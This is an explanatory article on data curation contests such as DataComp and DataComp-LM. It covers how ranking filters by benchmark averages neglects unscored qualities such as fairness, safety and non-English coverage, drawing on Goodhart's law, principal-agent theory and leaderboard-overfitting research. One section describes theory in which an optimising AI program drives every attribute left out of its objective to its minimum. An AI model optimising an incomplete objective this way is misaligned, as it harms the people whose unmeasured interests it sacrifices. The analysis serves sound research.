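# Data curation leaderboards: what is lost when training-data filters are ranked by benchmark scores

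## How a data curation contest works

A data curation contest is a competition to choose the best training data for a machine learning model. The organisers fix the model, the training code and the amount of computing, and they usually supply a large body of raw web data, called the candidate pool. Entrants decide which items to keep, using a rule or model called a filter. Every entry then goes through the same training run, and the resulting model is tested on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). Its scores, usually averaged into one number, determine the entry's place on the leaderboard. The best-known contests are DataComp, for images with captions, and DataComp-LM, for text. In most other machine learning competitions, everybody gets the same data and competes on the model.

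The ranking depends only on the benchmarks, so anything they do not test does not affect an entry's rank. A filter could throw out most pictures from one part of the world, or keep a lot of abusive text, and lose no points if no benchmark detects the problem. Whether real entries have such problems is an empirical question.

### Why training data need a filter

Large models learn from billions of examples that programs have collected from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. For image models, an example is usually a picture and its alt-text, the short description attached to it on a web page. A lot of this is junk. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the contest, gives the example of a bicycle photo captioned "IMG_2187.jpg", from which a model can't learn the word "bicycle". Text from the web has its own junk, such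 as menus and spam. Computing is expensive, which limits how many examples a model can train on, so every useless example takes the place of a useful one. Some of the material is also pornographic or abusive, which is a reason to remove it regardless of its effect on accuracy.

Before 2023, people had filtered web data for years with little controlled evidence about which filters worked. Companies kept their datasets private. Public datasets differed in source, size and filter all at once, so if one produced a better model, any of these differences could have been the reason.

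### One DataComp entry, from pool to score

Gadre and colleagues built the pool from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, which gave about 88 billion possible pairs of an image address and a caption. They tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. Automatic screening for explicit images and for obscene or threatening text removed about 19% of these. They then removed near-copies of the benchmarks' test images and drew the final 12.8 billion pairs at random from what was left. They also blurred the faces they could detect. All entrants therefore start from the same pool, with some safety work already done.

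An entrant first picks one of four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion or 12.8 billion pairs. Training took four hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 A100s at the largest. The entry is a list of ID numbers for items in the pool. An entrant can repeat an ID to give that item extra weight.

The number of training examples, counting repeats, always equals the size of the pool. At the largest scale, a participant who keeps 6.4 billion pairs trains on each pair twice, and one who keeps 3.2 billion trains on each four times. A strict filter therefore doesn't reduce training compute within the contest. It replaces pairs that the model would have seen once with repeats of the pairs that remain.

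The fixed model is a CLIP model, a type OpenAI introduced in 2021. One half turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both halves so that each image's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions in the same batch. The finished model can classify pictures without further training. To sort pet photos into 37 breeds, researchers write a short caption for each breed, and the model picks the caption whose vector lies closest to the image's. The share of photos it classifies correctly is its zero-shot accuracy.

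DataComp tests each model on 38 tasks. Most ask for classification: everyday objects, aircraft types, satellite photos, tumour tissue under a microscope. A few ask the model to match images with text. Each task has its own preferred measure, m, and the leaderboard score is the plain average:

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₃₈) / 38

All 38 tasks count equally, so a gain of ten percentage points on any one of them raises the leaderboard score by about a quarter of a point. Recognising handwritten digits counts for as much as ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 object categories. But six other tasks test ImageNet-style recognition under changed conditions, so this kind of skill makes up seven of the 38. On five tasks, every model scored close to random guessing whatever the filter. The organisers kept those tasks because removing them did not substantially change the results.

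### The baseline filters and what they achieved

The organisers ran more than three hundred experiments of their own to give entrants baselines to beat. Their "basic" filter keeps an image-caption pair if the caption is in English and not extremely short, and if the image is over 200 pixels on its smaller side and not too elongated.

CLIP score filtering uses an already trained CLIP model from OpenAI to score each image-caption pair. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the caption's vector, so a caption that fits its image should score high. The filter keeps every pair above a threshold, which is 0.243 when OpenAI's larger model is used to keep the top 30% of the pool. The method is somewhat circular, because one CLIP model is used to choose the training data for the next. An accurate caption would probably score low if OpenAI's model was trained on few examples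 of the object shown or of the caption's language. An older public dataset, LAION-2B, kept only pairs with an English caption and a score above 0.28 from OpenAI's smaller model.

The remaining baselines select for closeness to ImageNet. A text version keeps English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet category. The image version takes more steps:

1. Drop all pairs whose captions are very short or not in English.
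2. Sort the remaining images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures, using their CLIP vectors.
3. For every image in ImageNet's training set, find the nearest cluster.
4. Keep the clusters that at least one ImageNet image landed in, and discard the others.

The best filter overall was the intersection of this image-based method with the CLIP score. A pair had to pass both.

| Filter | Share of pool kept (1.28 billion scale) | ImageNet accuracy (1.28 billion) | Leaderboard score (1.28 billion) | Leaderboard score (12.8 billion) |
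|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.459 | 0.437 | 0.621 |
| Basic rules | 23% | 0.516 | 0.458 | not run |
| ImageNet names in caption | 25% | 0.561 | 0.466 | not run |
| Images close to ImageNet | 23% | 0.572 | 0.476 | not run |
| LAION-2B rule | 10% | 0.553 | 0.501 | 0.636 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 30% | 0.578 | 0.529 | 0.650 |
| Close to ImageNet and top 30% | 11% | 0.631 | 0.537 | 0.663 |

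At the largest scale, discarding almost nine tenths of the pool raised the average score from 0.621 to 0.663. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the smaller size alone does not explain the gain. ImageNet accuracy rose by more than the average did, from 72.3% to 79.2%, as might be expected from a filter that selects images resembling ImageNet's.

The average also hides losses on some of the tasks it includes. At the 1.28 billion scale, selecting captions by ImageNet names raised the leaderboard score by about three points, while performance on the matching tasks fell from 0.419 to 0.352. At the largest scale, the winner did slightly worse on matching than the LAION-2B rule did (0.608 against 0.620).

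Gadre and colleagues also tried balancing the data by running an object detector over the pool of 128 million examples and building a training set with equal numbers of examples for each of 1,203 object categories. The score dropped from 0.258 to 0.141. They suspect this happened because rare objects were repeated many times to fill their quota, so training often contrasted an example with a copy of itself. That is a problem with crude balancing in this type of training, and it doesn't show that variety is useless. Still, an entrant who tried this obvious fix for rare subjects would have ranked near the bottom of the leaderboard.

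### What the rules allow

In DataComp's filtering track, entrants may not change any part of the training, including the architecture, settings and steps. They may not run any code on the test images of the 38 tasks or let their algorithm depend on those images in any other way. They also may not look at a model's predictions on the test sets, even in aggregate. As a further safeguard, the organisers kept three test sets secret for the first year.

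The rules forbid using the tasks' test images, but entrants may use the tasks' supervised training sets, class labels and caption templates. Gadre and colleagues, for example, permit a filter that searches for the ImageNet label "triceratops". The winning baseline is also allowed because it compares the pool with ImageNet's training images and doesn't use the test images. A filter tuned to the 38 tasks is therefore a legitimate entry.

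A second track, Bring Your Own Data, lets entrants add outside sources as long as these contain no test images. The organisers may run their own safety checks on entries in this track and disqualify any that fail.

### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (2024), by a partly overlapping team, applied the design to text. The pool holds 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. Entrants can remove duplicates, filter documents or mix sources. Language models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are then trained on the resulting data using fixed recipes.

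The suite has 53 evaluations. The main number, the CORE score, averages 22 of them after a correction for guessing:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25% of answers right on average, so a model with 40% right answers scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. Random guessing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Without this correction, random guessing would score about 0.50 on a yes-or-no test.

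The winning baseline relies on a quality classifier, a model trained to tell "good" text from ordinary web text. The team first cleaned the pool with simple rules, kept the English documents and removed duplicates. They then trained the classifier with fastText, a small and very fast tool that judges a document mainly by the words and short phrases in it. The examples of good text were instructions with model-written answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and well-rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Ordinary web documents served as the contrast. The classifier scored every document in the pool, and the team kept the top tenth.

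"Quality" here means resemblance to helpful explanations and answers. The team chose this definition because more traditional examples of good writing, including Wikipedia, led to lower scores on the contest's own measurements. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset scored about 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. This was close to the score of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of similar size that used 6.6 times as much computing.

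### Earlier and newer contests

Data curation contests predate DataComp. In the Data-Centric AI Competition of 2021, entrants improved a small set of handwritten Roman numerals for a model they could not change. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022), in *DataPerf*, report that it drew 2,500 submissions and that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, against 90.2% for humans. Selecting and augmenting the data automatically worked better than finding and correcting wrong labels, which they had expected to win. The organisers also judged entries separately for innovation, so entrants could gain recognition without a top score.

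DataPerf then ran five challenges, on selecting speech data, selecting images, finding faulty data, buying data and writing prompts for image generators. Entrants in the speech challenge had to pick the few examples that would best train a detector of spoken words in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. Each language had its own leaderboards, so a good English score could not make up for a poor Indonesian one, as it could in a single average.

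Several such contests are current in 2026. The newest member of the DataComp family covers vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *DataComp-VLM*, assembled 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens and up to 52 benchmarks. They found that the proportions of different kinds of data matter more than filtering, and that mixtures heavy in instruction data beat those heavy in captions. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on their best dataset scored 63.6% on the 33 core tasks, 5.4 points more than with the best earlier open dataset. The project requires substantial computing resources, and EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)* lists a European public grant of 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer for it, running from December 2025 to June 2026.

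A smaller contest, Data Curation for Vision-Language Reasoning (DCVLR), ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Entrants could submit at most 10,000 training examples from any source, without knowing which model the organisers would train. According to NeurIPS's *DCVLR* page, the winning team scored 46.12%, and four of the eight ranked teams finished below the baseline. *DCVLR Competition Results*, from Oumi, a company that helped organise the contest, gives that baseline as 38.83% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten benchmarks. After the prize round closed in October 2025, the organisers kept accepting entries for a rolling leaderboard.

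*DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has language models prepare the training data from raw books and documents. The paper says that a data preparation decision "counts only if it leads to better models", which is the principle behind all these contests.

### The organisers' case

The main argument for contests is that they make comparison possible. Gadre and colleagues point out that researchers had run thousands of careful experiments on model design while treating each dataset as a finished whole. With the pool and the training fixed, a difference in score has to come from the choice of data (or from chance). The contest also let them separate the effect of a dataset's source from that of its filter for the first time. They applied LAION-2B's filter to their own pool and compared the result with the real LAION-2B at equal size. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3%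 and 55.7%, so the two raw sources were about equally good.

A dataset might win only under the contest's particular training setup. The organisers tested this at the 128 million scale with seven baseline filters. The new ranking by leaderboard score had a correlation of 0.98 with the original when they doubled the batch size, and 0.87 when they used a different type of image network. Seven filters are not many, and several of them are similar, but the result is some evidence that the rankings hold under other training setups.

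Contests also create public datasets. DataComp's best filter produced DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet. OpenAI's model with the same architecture and computing reached 75.5%, and OpenAI never released its training data. Better data also reduce the computing needed for training. The DataComp-1B model slightly outperformed a larger one trained on LAION-2B with about nine times as much computing.

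These benefits seem real, and they matter for judging the criticism. A company that builds its dataset in private presumably looks at benchmark scores too. If ranking by scores removes something valuable from the data, outsiders can at least inspect the filters and datasets from a public contest.

### What the scores include and what they leave out

DataComp's score, an average over 38 tasks, gives some weight to minorities. Two of the tasks were included for diversity. Dollar Street consists of photos of household items from homes at very different income levels, and GeoDE of photos of everyday objects from six world regions. Both are scored by worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy for the income group or region where the model does worst. FMoW, a satellite-image task, is also scored on its worst region. An entrant who neglects the weakest group on these tests gets a lower score, though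 each test carries only one thirty-eighth of the weight.

The face tests do not count towards the leaderboard score. Gadre and colleagues ran their best models on FairFace and UTKFace, two sets of face photos labelled by race, gender and age, and reported the results separately. On FairFace, the model from the filtering track predicted the labelled gender for 91.3% of white men and 79.3% of Black men. A new filter could double or close that gap without changing its rank. The organisers were cautious about these tests because they regard race and gender as poor categories for a classifier, and they say that nobody should use these models for decisions about people.

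None of the 38 tasks measures whether a model has picked up abusive associations. The class names and captions in the tests are in English, so an entrant has little to gain from keeping captions in other languages, and the winning filter drops them in its first step.

DataComp-LM is similar. Its 53 evaluations include a few tests of social bias, such as BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. None of these are among the 22 tasks in the CORE score. CORE also barely covers languages other than English, apart from one task in which the model identifies the language of a sentence. *DataComp-LM* lists fairness, safety and multilingual performance among the things it did not specifically evaluate.

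The vision-language contest partly addresses the language gap. mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, which describes a reference model, divides the core score into six categories, including multilingual performance. The others are general understanding, knowledge, reading text and charts, detailed vision and text-only tasks, so safety still has no category. The NeurIPS contest required teams to submit their datasets for moderation of hateful and toxic content before they could compete. Datasets that passed then competed on accuracy alone, so one with no such content earned no more credit for safety than one that barely passed.

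## What theory predicts when only part of what matters is scored

Long before datasets were ranked, economists studied employers who can measure part of a worker's job and pay only for that part. AI researchers later studied the same problem with an optimising program in place of the worker. In both literatures the unmeasured part tends to suffer, but how much depends on the assumptions, and a data curation contest fits some of those assumptions better than others.

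### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. People now usually quote a looser version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind this effect, which often occur together.

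The simplest mechanism is regressional. Suppose a measure M equals the true goal G plus random noise. Picking the highest M then favors entries with high noise as well as high G. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal spread, an entry that measures 10 has a true value of 5 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are probably still better than average, so this mechanism exaggerates the winner's lead but doesn't make the choice a bad one.

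Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a range where the usual relationship between a score and what it stands for no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may predict damage well on ordinary days but read too low in storms. A strict filter runs a similar risk because it keeps only the pairs with the highest CLIP scores. A score that separates junk from decent captions in the middle of the pool may reflect something other than caption quality at the top.

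In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The equivalent in data curation would be copying test answers into the training data.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A contest has the same structure, since the organisers want good datasets and the entrants want to win. These goals can diverge even if nobody cheats, because DataComp's rules allow entrants to tune a filter to its 38 tasks.

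El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or does harm depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can move the outcome away from the goal. It is hard to check how common they are for a benchmark average, since nobody can write down the true goal.

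### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) builds a model from an objection to paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents said teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

A teacher divides effort between task 1 (basic skills), which the school can measure, and task 2 (higher-order thinking), which it can't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured results. If measurement is exact and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best rate is

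α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2 is worth to the school. C₂₂ is how fast the teacher's cost of extra effort on task 2 rises with effort on task 2, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with effort on task 1. If the tasks are independent, C₁₂ is zero and the school should pay the full value B₁. If they compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more than B₁.

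Economists call tasks substitutes when they compete and complements when they help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these relationships to the trade-offs between dimensions of an AI system's output.

The paper's first proposition covers an extreme case, a building contractor who works on someone's home. The customer can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. How burdensome the job is for the contractor depends only on total effort, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all effort into it. Without a bonus, the contractor has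 no preference between the tasks and will divide the effort as the customer asks.

A leaderboard can't offer a fixed wage, so its entrants are like a contractor who works for the bonus alone. They may have other motives, such as their reputation. Organisers can also reward other things, as the Data-Centric AI Competition did by judging innovation separately.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. DataComp's organisers did something similar when they blurred faces in the pool and screened it for explicit images before the contest. Entrants can't undo that work to gain points, although a filter could still favour whatever the screening missed.

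### Optimising an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with a program that optimises whatever objective it receives. The world has L attributes that people care about, but the objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model makes these assumptions:

- People's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
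- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of a limited resource.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The objective is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the program pushes it as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 states that if the process settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the program could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included one, so the process would not have settled. The paper calls this result unsurprising and notes that the final state may not be a bad one.

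Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective, any omitted attribute and any u, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below that threshold, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or less. The converse also holds.

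Diminishing returns guarantee compactness under some further conditions. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource must never rise and must tend to zero. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the rate at which increasing any attribute uses resources must stay above some fixed positive amount.

The paper illustrates the model with a content recommender. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, the recommender ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.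 Filtering may well follow the same pattern, since removing captions like "IMG_2187.jpg" should help with almost any skill.

The resource limit fits data contests well because every DataComp entry at a given scale trains on the same number of examples. Unlimited loss fits less well. Accuracy on photos from a neglected region can't fall below zero, so Theorem 1 is more relevant for coverage. The harm a model might do after training on abusive material has no such obvious limit. Entrants also stop after a finite number of attempts, possibly well before they reach the extreme.

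Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be prevented if the program holds the omitted attributes constant, or if people keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most in the current state. The second remedy also requires that the program not waste resources or move too fast for people to react.

### A worked example with a data budget

Suppose an entrant has a data budget of 1 and splits it between a scored skill and an unscored one. If a share x goes to the scored skill, the model's ability at it is √x, and its ability at the unscored skill is √(1 − x). The square roots represent diminishing returns. If both skills counted equally, the best split would be half and half, with about 0.71 on each. Ranking on the scored skill alone favours x = 1, which drives the unscored skill to zero. (This is the recommender example with two attributes, since the squares of the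 two skills add up to the budget.)

If 30% of the data serve both skills, an entrant who devotes the whole budget to the scored skill still trains the unscored skill on that 30%, so the unscored skill falls only to √0.3, or about 0.55. In general, the unscored skill is √(1.3 − x), where x is now the fraction of the data that serves the scored skill, including the shared 30%.

| Data serving the scored skill | Scored skill | Unscored skill, no shared data | Unscored skill, 30% shared |
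|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Without shared data, ranking on one skill gives a combined ability of 1.00 out of a possible 1.41, a loss of 29%. With shared data, it gives 1.55 out of a possible 1.61, a loss of 4%. The loss therefore depends on how much the two skills compete for the same budget. Theorem 1's assumption about resources fails in the shared case, because lowering the unscored skill below 0.55 does not raise the scored one.

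The last step towards the top of the ranking also reduces the unscored skill the most. Without shared data, going from 0.90 to 1.00 raises the scored skill by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.32. If the leading entries are close together, a gain of 0.05 could decide which one ranks first.

Real data probably include both cases. A pair with a Swahili caption takes a place that an English one could fill, and DataComp's tests are in English. A photo of a Nigerian kitchen with an accurate English caption could improve both recognition of household objects in general and coverage of Nigeria.

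Strict filters also fill the training budget with repeated data, and each repeat presumably teaches the model less. At some point an entrant might be able to replace repeats with data for an unscored skill without losing rank. The entrant would have no reason to do so from the ranking alone but, like the contractor without a bonus, might do it if asked.

### Overfitting through repeated submission

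A leaderboard score can also be an inaccurate measure of the intended skill. If people repeatedly submit to the same test set and keep whatever scores better, they may fit the quirks of those test items. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how someone who knows nothing about the task can exploit this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the attack goes as follows:

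1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among those lists.

The kept lists agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. In the simulation, the final submission scored much better than chance on the 4,000 answers that determined the public score, but only at chance on another 8,000 that did not. With k submissions and n test items, this attack can distort the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

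Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so participants learn nothing from small fluctuations. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is very likely to stay within a bound that grows like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If submissions increase from 10 to 1,000, √k grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by less than half. A participant can weaken this protection by using several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

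Blum and Hardt also ran a version that sets its margin automatically on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the top public entry differed significantly from only two of the next nine. Much of the order near the top could therefore have been due to chance.

In practice, adaptive overfitting seems to be rare. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores each submission on a public and a private part of the test set and reveals the private scores only at the end, so a large gap between the two would suggest overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits. One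 possible reason for the rarity, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their old best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

The risk is probably small in data contests too, at least at the larger scales, where every score requires an expensive training run. But a Ladder would offer limited protection, because most of DataComp's test sets are public and only the rules stop entrants from using them on their own computers.

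### Tailoring data to the kind of task

An entrant can also choose data that suit the kind of task in the benchmark, and fresh test items can't detect this. In the budget example, the entry with x = 1 would get a perfect score on any new questions about the scored skill. Someone who adds pictures of digits because some of the tasks involve digits gets a model that really is better at reading digits. The score is accurate but a poor guide to how good the dataset is for other purposes.

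The Ladder's guarantee doesn't help here, because it only ensures that the score stays close to the true score on the same kind of items. The Kaggle results don't help either, since the public and private items normally come from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in the type of data, but they suggest that such changes may be a more pressing problem than reused test sets. Detecting tailoring requires a held-out benchmark with different tasks, regions or languages.

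### Contamination as a game

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English language models, describes contamination as a game between developers. Each developer directly or indirectly chooses a contamination level c. Contamination gives a model an advantage m on benchmarks, but it makes the model's writing worse and is detected with probability p(c).

The team thinks people currently value higher benchmark scores more than the quality lost to contamination, and that no method reliably detects mild contamination. If so, a developer's best level of contamination is above zero. That level would fall if contamination helped less on benchmarks, if it did more damage to task performance, or if detection methods improved.

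These are judgements about the industry, and the team did not estimate the quantities. Its own conduct is some evidence for them. The team did not remove test questions from its training data, partly because it expected comparisons with models whose developers hadn't done so either. It also deliberately trained one variant on test sets, which achieved competitive scores but wrote moderately worse. Contamination can also rise unintentionally if a quality classifier gives higher scores to text that looks like test questions.

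The game partly fits data contests. Entrants compete for a benchmark edge, but cheating is riskier than in a private company because each entry in DataComp's filtering track is a list of items that the organisers can check. However, entrants are allowed to tailor their data to the tasks, which gives them the edge with no risk of punishment.

### Competition between developers

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers of large language models who invest in several capabilities, such as maths and coding. Each developer's production function determines how much capability an investment yields. The evaluator gives each capability a weight. A developer's payoff is its weighted average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of its investment.

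If all developers have the same production function and returns diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same mix of capabilities. Developers with different strengths can specialise. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival in one capability and invests only in that capability. But in another example, the shared weights lead two developers with very different production functions to build almost the same mix.

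Under this payoff, a capability with zero weight also gets no investment of its own, as in the budget example without shared data. It can improve only as a by-product of investment in something else.

The paper compares these ideas with data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%. Developers still kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's score stayed on the same side of the expected score in every quarter. This is mildly encouraging for diversity, although the paper doesn't claim that leaderboards caused either pattern. The leaderboard measures all of these categories, so the data can't show what happens to qualities it doesn't measure.

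A data contest is closer to the case of identical production functions than the market for language models is. Entrants use the same model and training code, and often the same data pool, which removes many of the differences that could sustain variety. They still differ in their ideas and in how much computing they can use to test filters. The theoretical model therefore suggests that entries may drift towards similar data, determined by the benchmark weights. This prediction is uncertain partly because it assumes that developers maximise their average win rate. If only first place counts, an entrant who is behind might do better with an unusual filter.

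## What entrants did to raise their scores

Some entrants have published detailed accounts of their methods. These accounts show whether people tailor data to the scored tasks, as the theory predicts, and what else changes when they do. One of the fullest is by a ByteDance team that entered DataComp in 2023.

### The ByteDance entry

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, describe an entry at the scale of 128 million pairs, of which they could download 120.7 million. They began with general cleaning, removing near-copies, very elongated images, meaningless captions that appeared over a thousand times, and captions that weren't in English. Their examples of deleted captions include some in Japanese, Greek, Hindi and Thai. They list the language rule among their most useful text rules, which makes sense when the tests are in English. They also dropped pictures in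 which faces filled more than 40% of the frame, because DataComp blurs faces.

Next they filtered by CLIP score, but mirrored every image before scoring it. OpenAI's CLIP models can read text in images, so a picture of the words "summer sale" with the caption "summer sale" scores well even if it shows nothing else. Mirroring makes writing hard to read but leaves objects recognisable. This worked better than the ordinary score when they kept 40% of the data or less. They admit that pictures containing text are useful for tasks that involve reading, and that filters should strike a better balance. They had little reason to look for one in DataComp, because accuracy on Rendered SST2, where a model has to judge whether a sentence shown as an image is positive or negative, was close to random guessing anyway.

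The tailoring came after this. The ByteDance team took the same 100,000 image clusters as DataComp's best baseline, but compared them with many tasks instead of ImageNet alone to decide how much of each cluster to keep:

1. Collect the training images of the 22 tasks that have a separate training set.
2. For each of these images, find the clusters whose centres are similar enough to it, and split one vote equally among them.
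3. Rescale the votes so that every task has the same influence, and add them up to get a weight for each cluster.
4. Build a dataset of about 24 million pairs, in which each cluster's share equals its weight. Within a cluster, take the pairs with the highest mirrored CLIP scores.

A cluster with a weight of one ten-thousandth gets about 2,400 places. A cluster that resembles none of the training images gets no places of its own, but its best pairs can still fill places left over from clusters too small to fill their share.

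The team then repeated the pairs with the best scores, removed images that were too similar to each other, and added pictures of digits. The table shows averages over ten training runs, except for the unfiltered pool.

| Step added | Different pairs kept | Leaderboard score | ImageNet | Image-text matching | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 128 million | 0.258 | 0.176 | 0.219 | not given |
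| General cleaning | 96 million | 0.274 | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.089 |
| Mirrored CLIP score | 54 million | 0.322 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.106 |
| Likeness to 22 tasks | 24 million | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.260 | 0.141 |
| Repeating the best pairs | 24 million | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.260 | 0.122 |
| Removing similar images | 22 million | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.263 | 0.122 |
| Adding digit images | 23 million | 0.362 | 0.318 | 0.258 | 0.304 |

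Selecting data that resembled the tasks raised the leaderboard score by three points. It raised ImageNet accuracy by more than five points but lowered the score on the matching tasks by one point.

### The arithmetic of the digit images

Two of DataComp's 38 tasks, MNIST and SVHN, ask the model to recognise digits. The team noticed that the baselines did badly on both. They used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to search the whole pool for pictures with digits, and added 1.6 million of them to their dataset. These pictures were 1.3% of the pool and about 7% of the final dataset's 23 million pairs.

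Average accuracy on the two digit tasks rose from 0.122 to 0.304, a gain of 0.182. On its own, this should have raised the leaderboard score by

2 × 0.182 / 38 ≈ 0.0096

The score rose by only 0.003, so results on the other 36 tasks must have fallen by a combined 0.25, or about 0.7 percentage points each on average. These figures are inferences from the table by Yu and colleagues, who don't report them but do note that tasks compete for the fixed training budget. ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.1 points and matching by half a point.

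Even the overall gain of 0.003 is uncertain. When the team trained repeatedly on the same data, the leaderboard score varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004. Averaged over ten runs, the gain is just under two standard errors, so it is probably real. With one run of each dataset, though, the version without the extra digits could easily have scored higher. The paper's headline improvement of "over 4%" on DataComp's best baseline also depends on luck, since it matches the best of the ten runs (0.371), while the average run beat that baseline by 3.4 points.

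Before this step, the model could hardly read digits, since guessing among ten digits gives 0.10. The team suspects that CLIP score filtering had removed many useful pictures of digits. If so, the benchmarks exposed a gap in coverage and the entrants repaired it, as a leaderboard is supposed to encourage. But they noticed the gap only because two tasks test digits. If the filter had also removed most pictures of Andean weaving, the scores would probably not have shown it, and nobody would have looked for the missing pictures.

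### Making the tests the definition of quality

Apple's *benchmark-targeted ranking* avoids most of this tinkering. The method, introduced in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), rates a web document by its similarity to benchmark questions. The Apple team tested it outside the contest, on a cleaned version of DataComp-LM's data.

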